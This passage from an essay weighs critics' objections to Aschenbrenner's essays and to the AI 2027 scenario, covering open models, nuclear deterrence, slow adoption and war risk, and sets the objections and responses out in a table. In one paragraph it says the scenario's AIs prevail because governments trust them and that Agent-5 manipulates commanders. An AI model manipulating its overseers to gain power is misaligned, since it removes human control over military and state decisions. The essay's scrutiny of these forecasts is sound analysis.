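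The clear failure is Aschenbrenner's prediction that open models, which anyone can download and run, would fade as the leading laboratories kept their best methods secret. The scorecard treats this as a problem for the geopolitical core of his argument, and that seems right. He wants America to build a two-year lead by locking down its laboratories, but secrecy helps much less if other developers keep releasing strong models. A rival could also use an open model some months behind the best to develop countermeasures. A lead may still be possible, since a final jump to superintelligence might happen inside one guarded laboratory.

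Aschenbrenner has not responded to his critics or changed his strongest military claims since June 2024. One of these is that the country leading in AI could destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent. Critics have since published detailed objections about submarines, decoys and command networks. He may have good answers. One could be that billions of automated scientists would find methods no critic has considered, but he made that argument in the original essays, and the critics were responding to it.

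### Which objections have an answer

The AI Futures Project has a better record, and a very uneven one.

| Objection | Who raised it | The project's response |
|---|---|---|
| The date is too early or too certain | Kannegieter, about Aschenbrenner; many others | Met: it publishes medians, grades and revisions |
| Several American companies are level | Harms | Met: a new scenario and a smaller estimated lead |
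| China could catch up | Philip, Harms | Answered with evidence about chips, but only for an early takeoff |
| Institutions adopt slowly | Narayanan and Kapoor, Weisiger | Some evidence for software; for factories, mostly an appeal to superintelligence |
| Defenses would improve too | Buterin, Rehman | No direct answer; the Mossad comparison assumes a weak defender |
| Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike | Fearon | None found |
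| Forces must replace their losses | Weisiger | None found, though the scenario imagines huge robot production |
| Machines lack the judgment to command | Lindsay | None found |
| The race could cause a war | Katzke and Futerman, Mueller | It wants a pause and a treaty, but gives no estimate of the risk |

*AI 2027* could reasonably answer that some of these objections don't affect its scenario. Its AIs win because both governments trust them, which could happen even if every submarine stayed hidden. Lindsay's objection matters little for the same reason, since Agent-5 needs to be good at manipulating commanders more than it needs to be a good commander. Aschenbrenner can't use this defense, because his argument requires a country to defeat its rival.

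But the summary of *AI 2027* also states, outside the story, that the leading country would by default gain a decisive military advantage, and the project has not withdrawn or explained that claim. It could explain it with the method it already uses for AI research. For one weapon, such as the fleet of undersea drones, it could estimate how long design, testing, production and deployment would take, how much AI would shorten each step, and how long China would need to respond. Critics could then dispute the numbers, as Newman did with takeoff.

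The project has recently turned to policy proposals. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls the least bad plan it knows of, and in its November update it asks for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Governments that took this advice would not test whether a short lead is decisive. But the missing estimate will matter a great deal if they refuse because they think it is.
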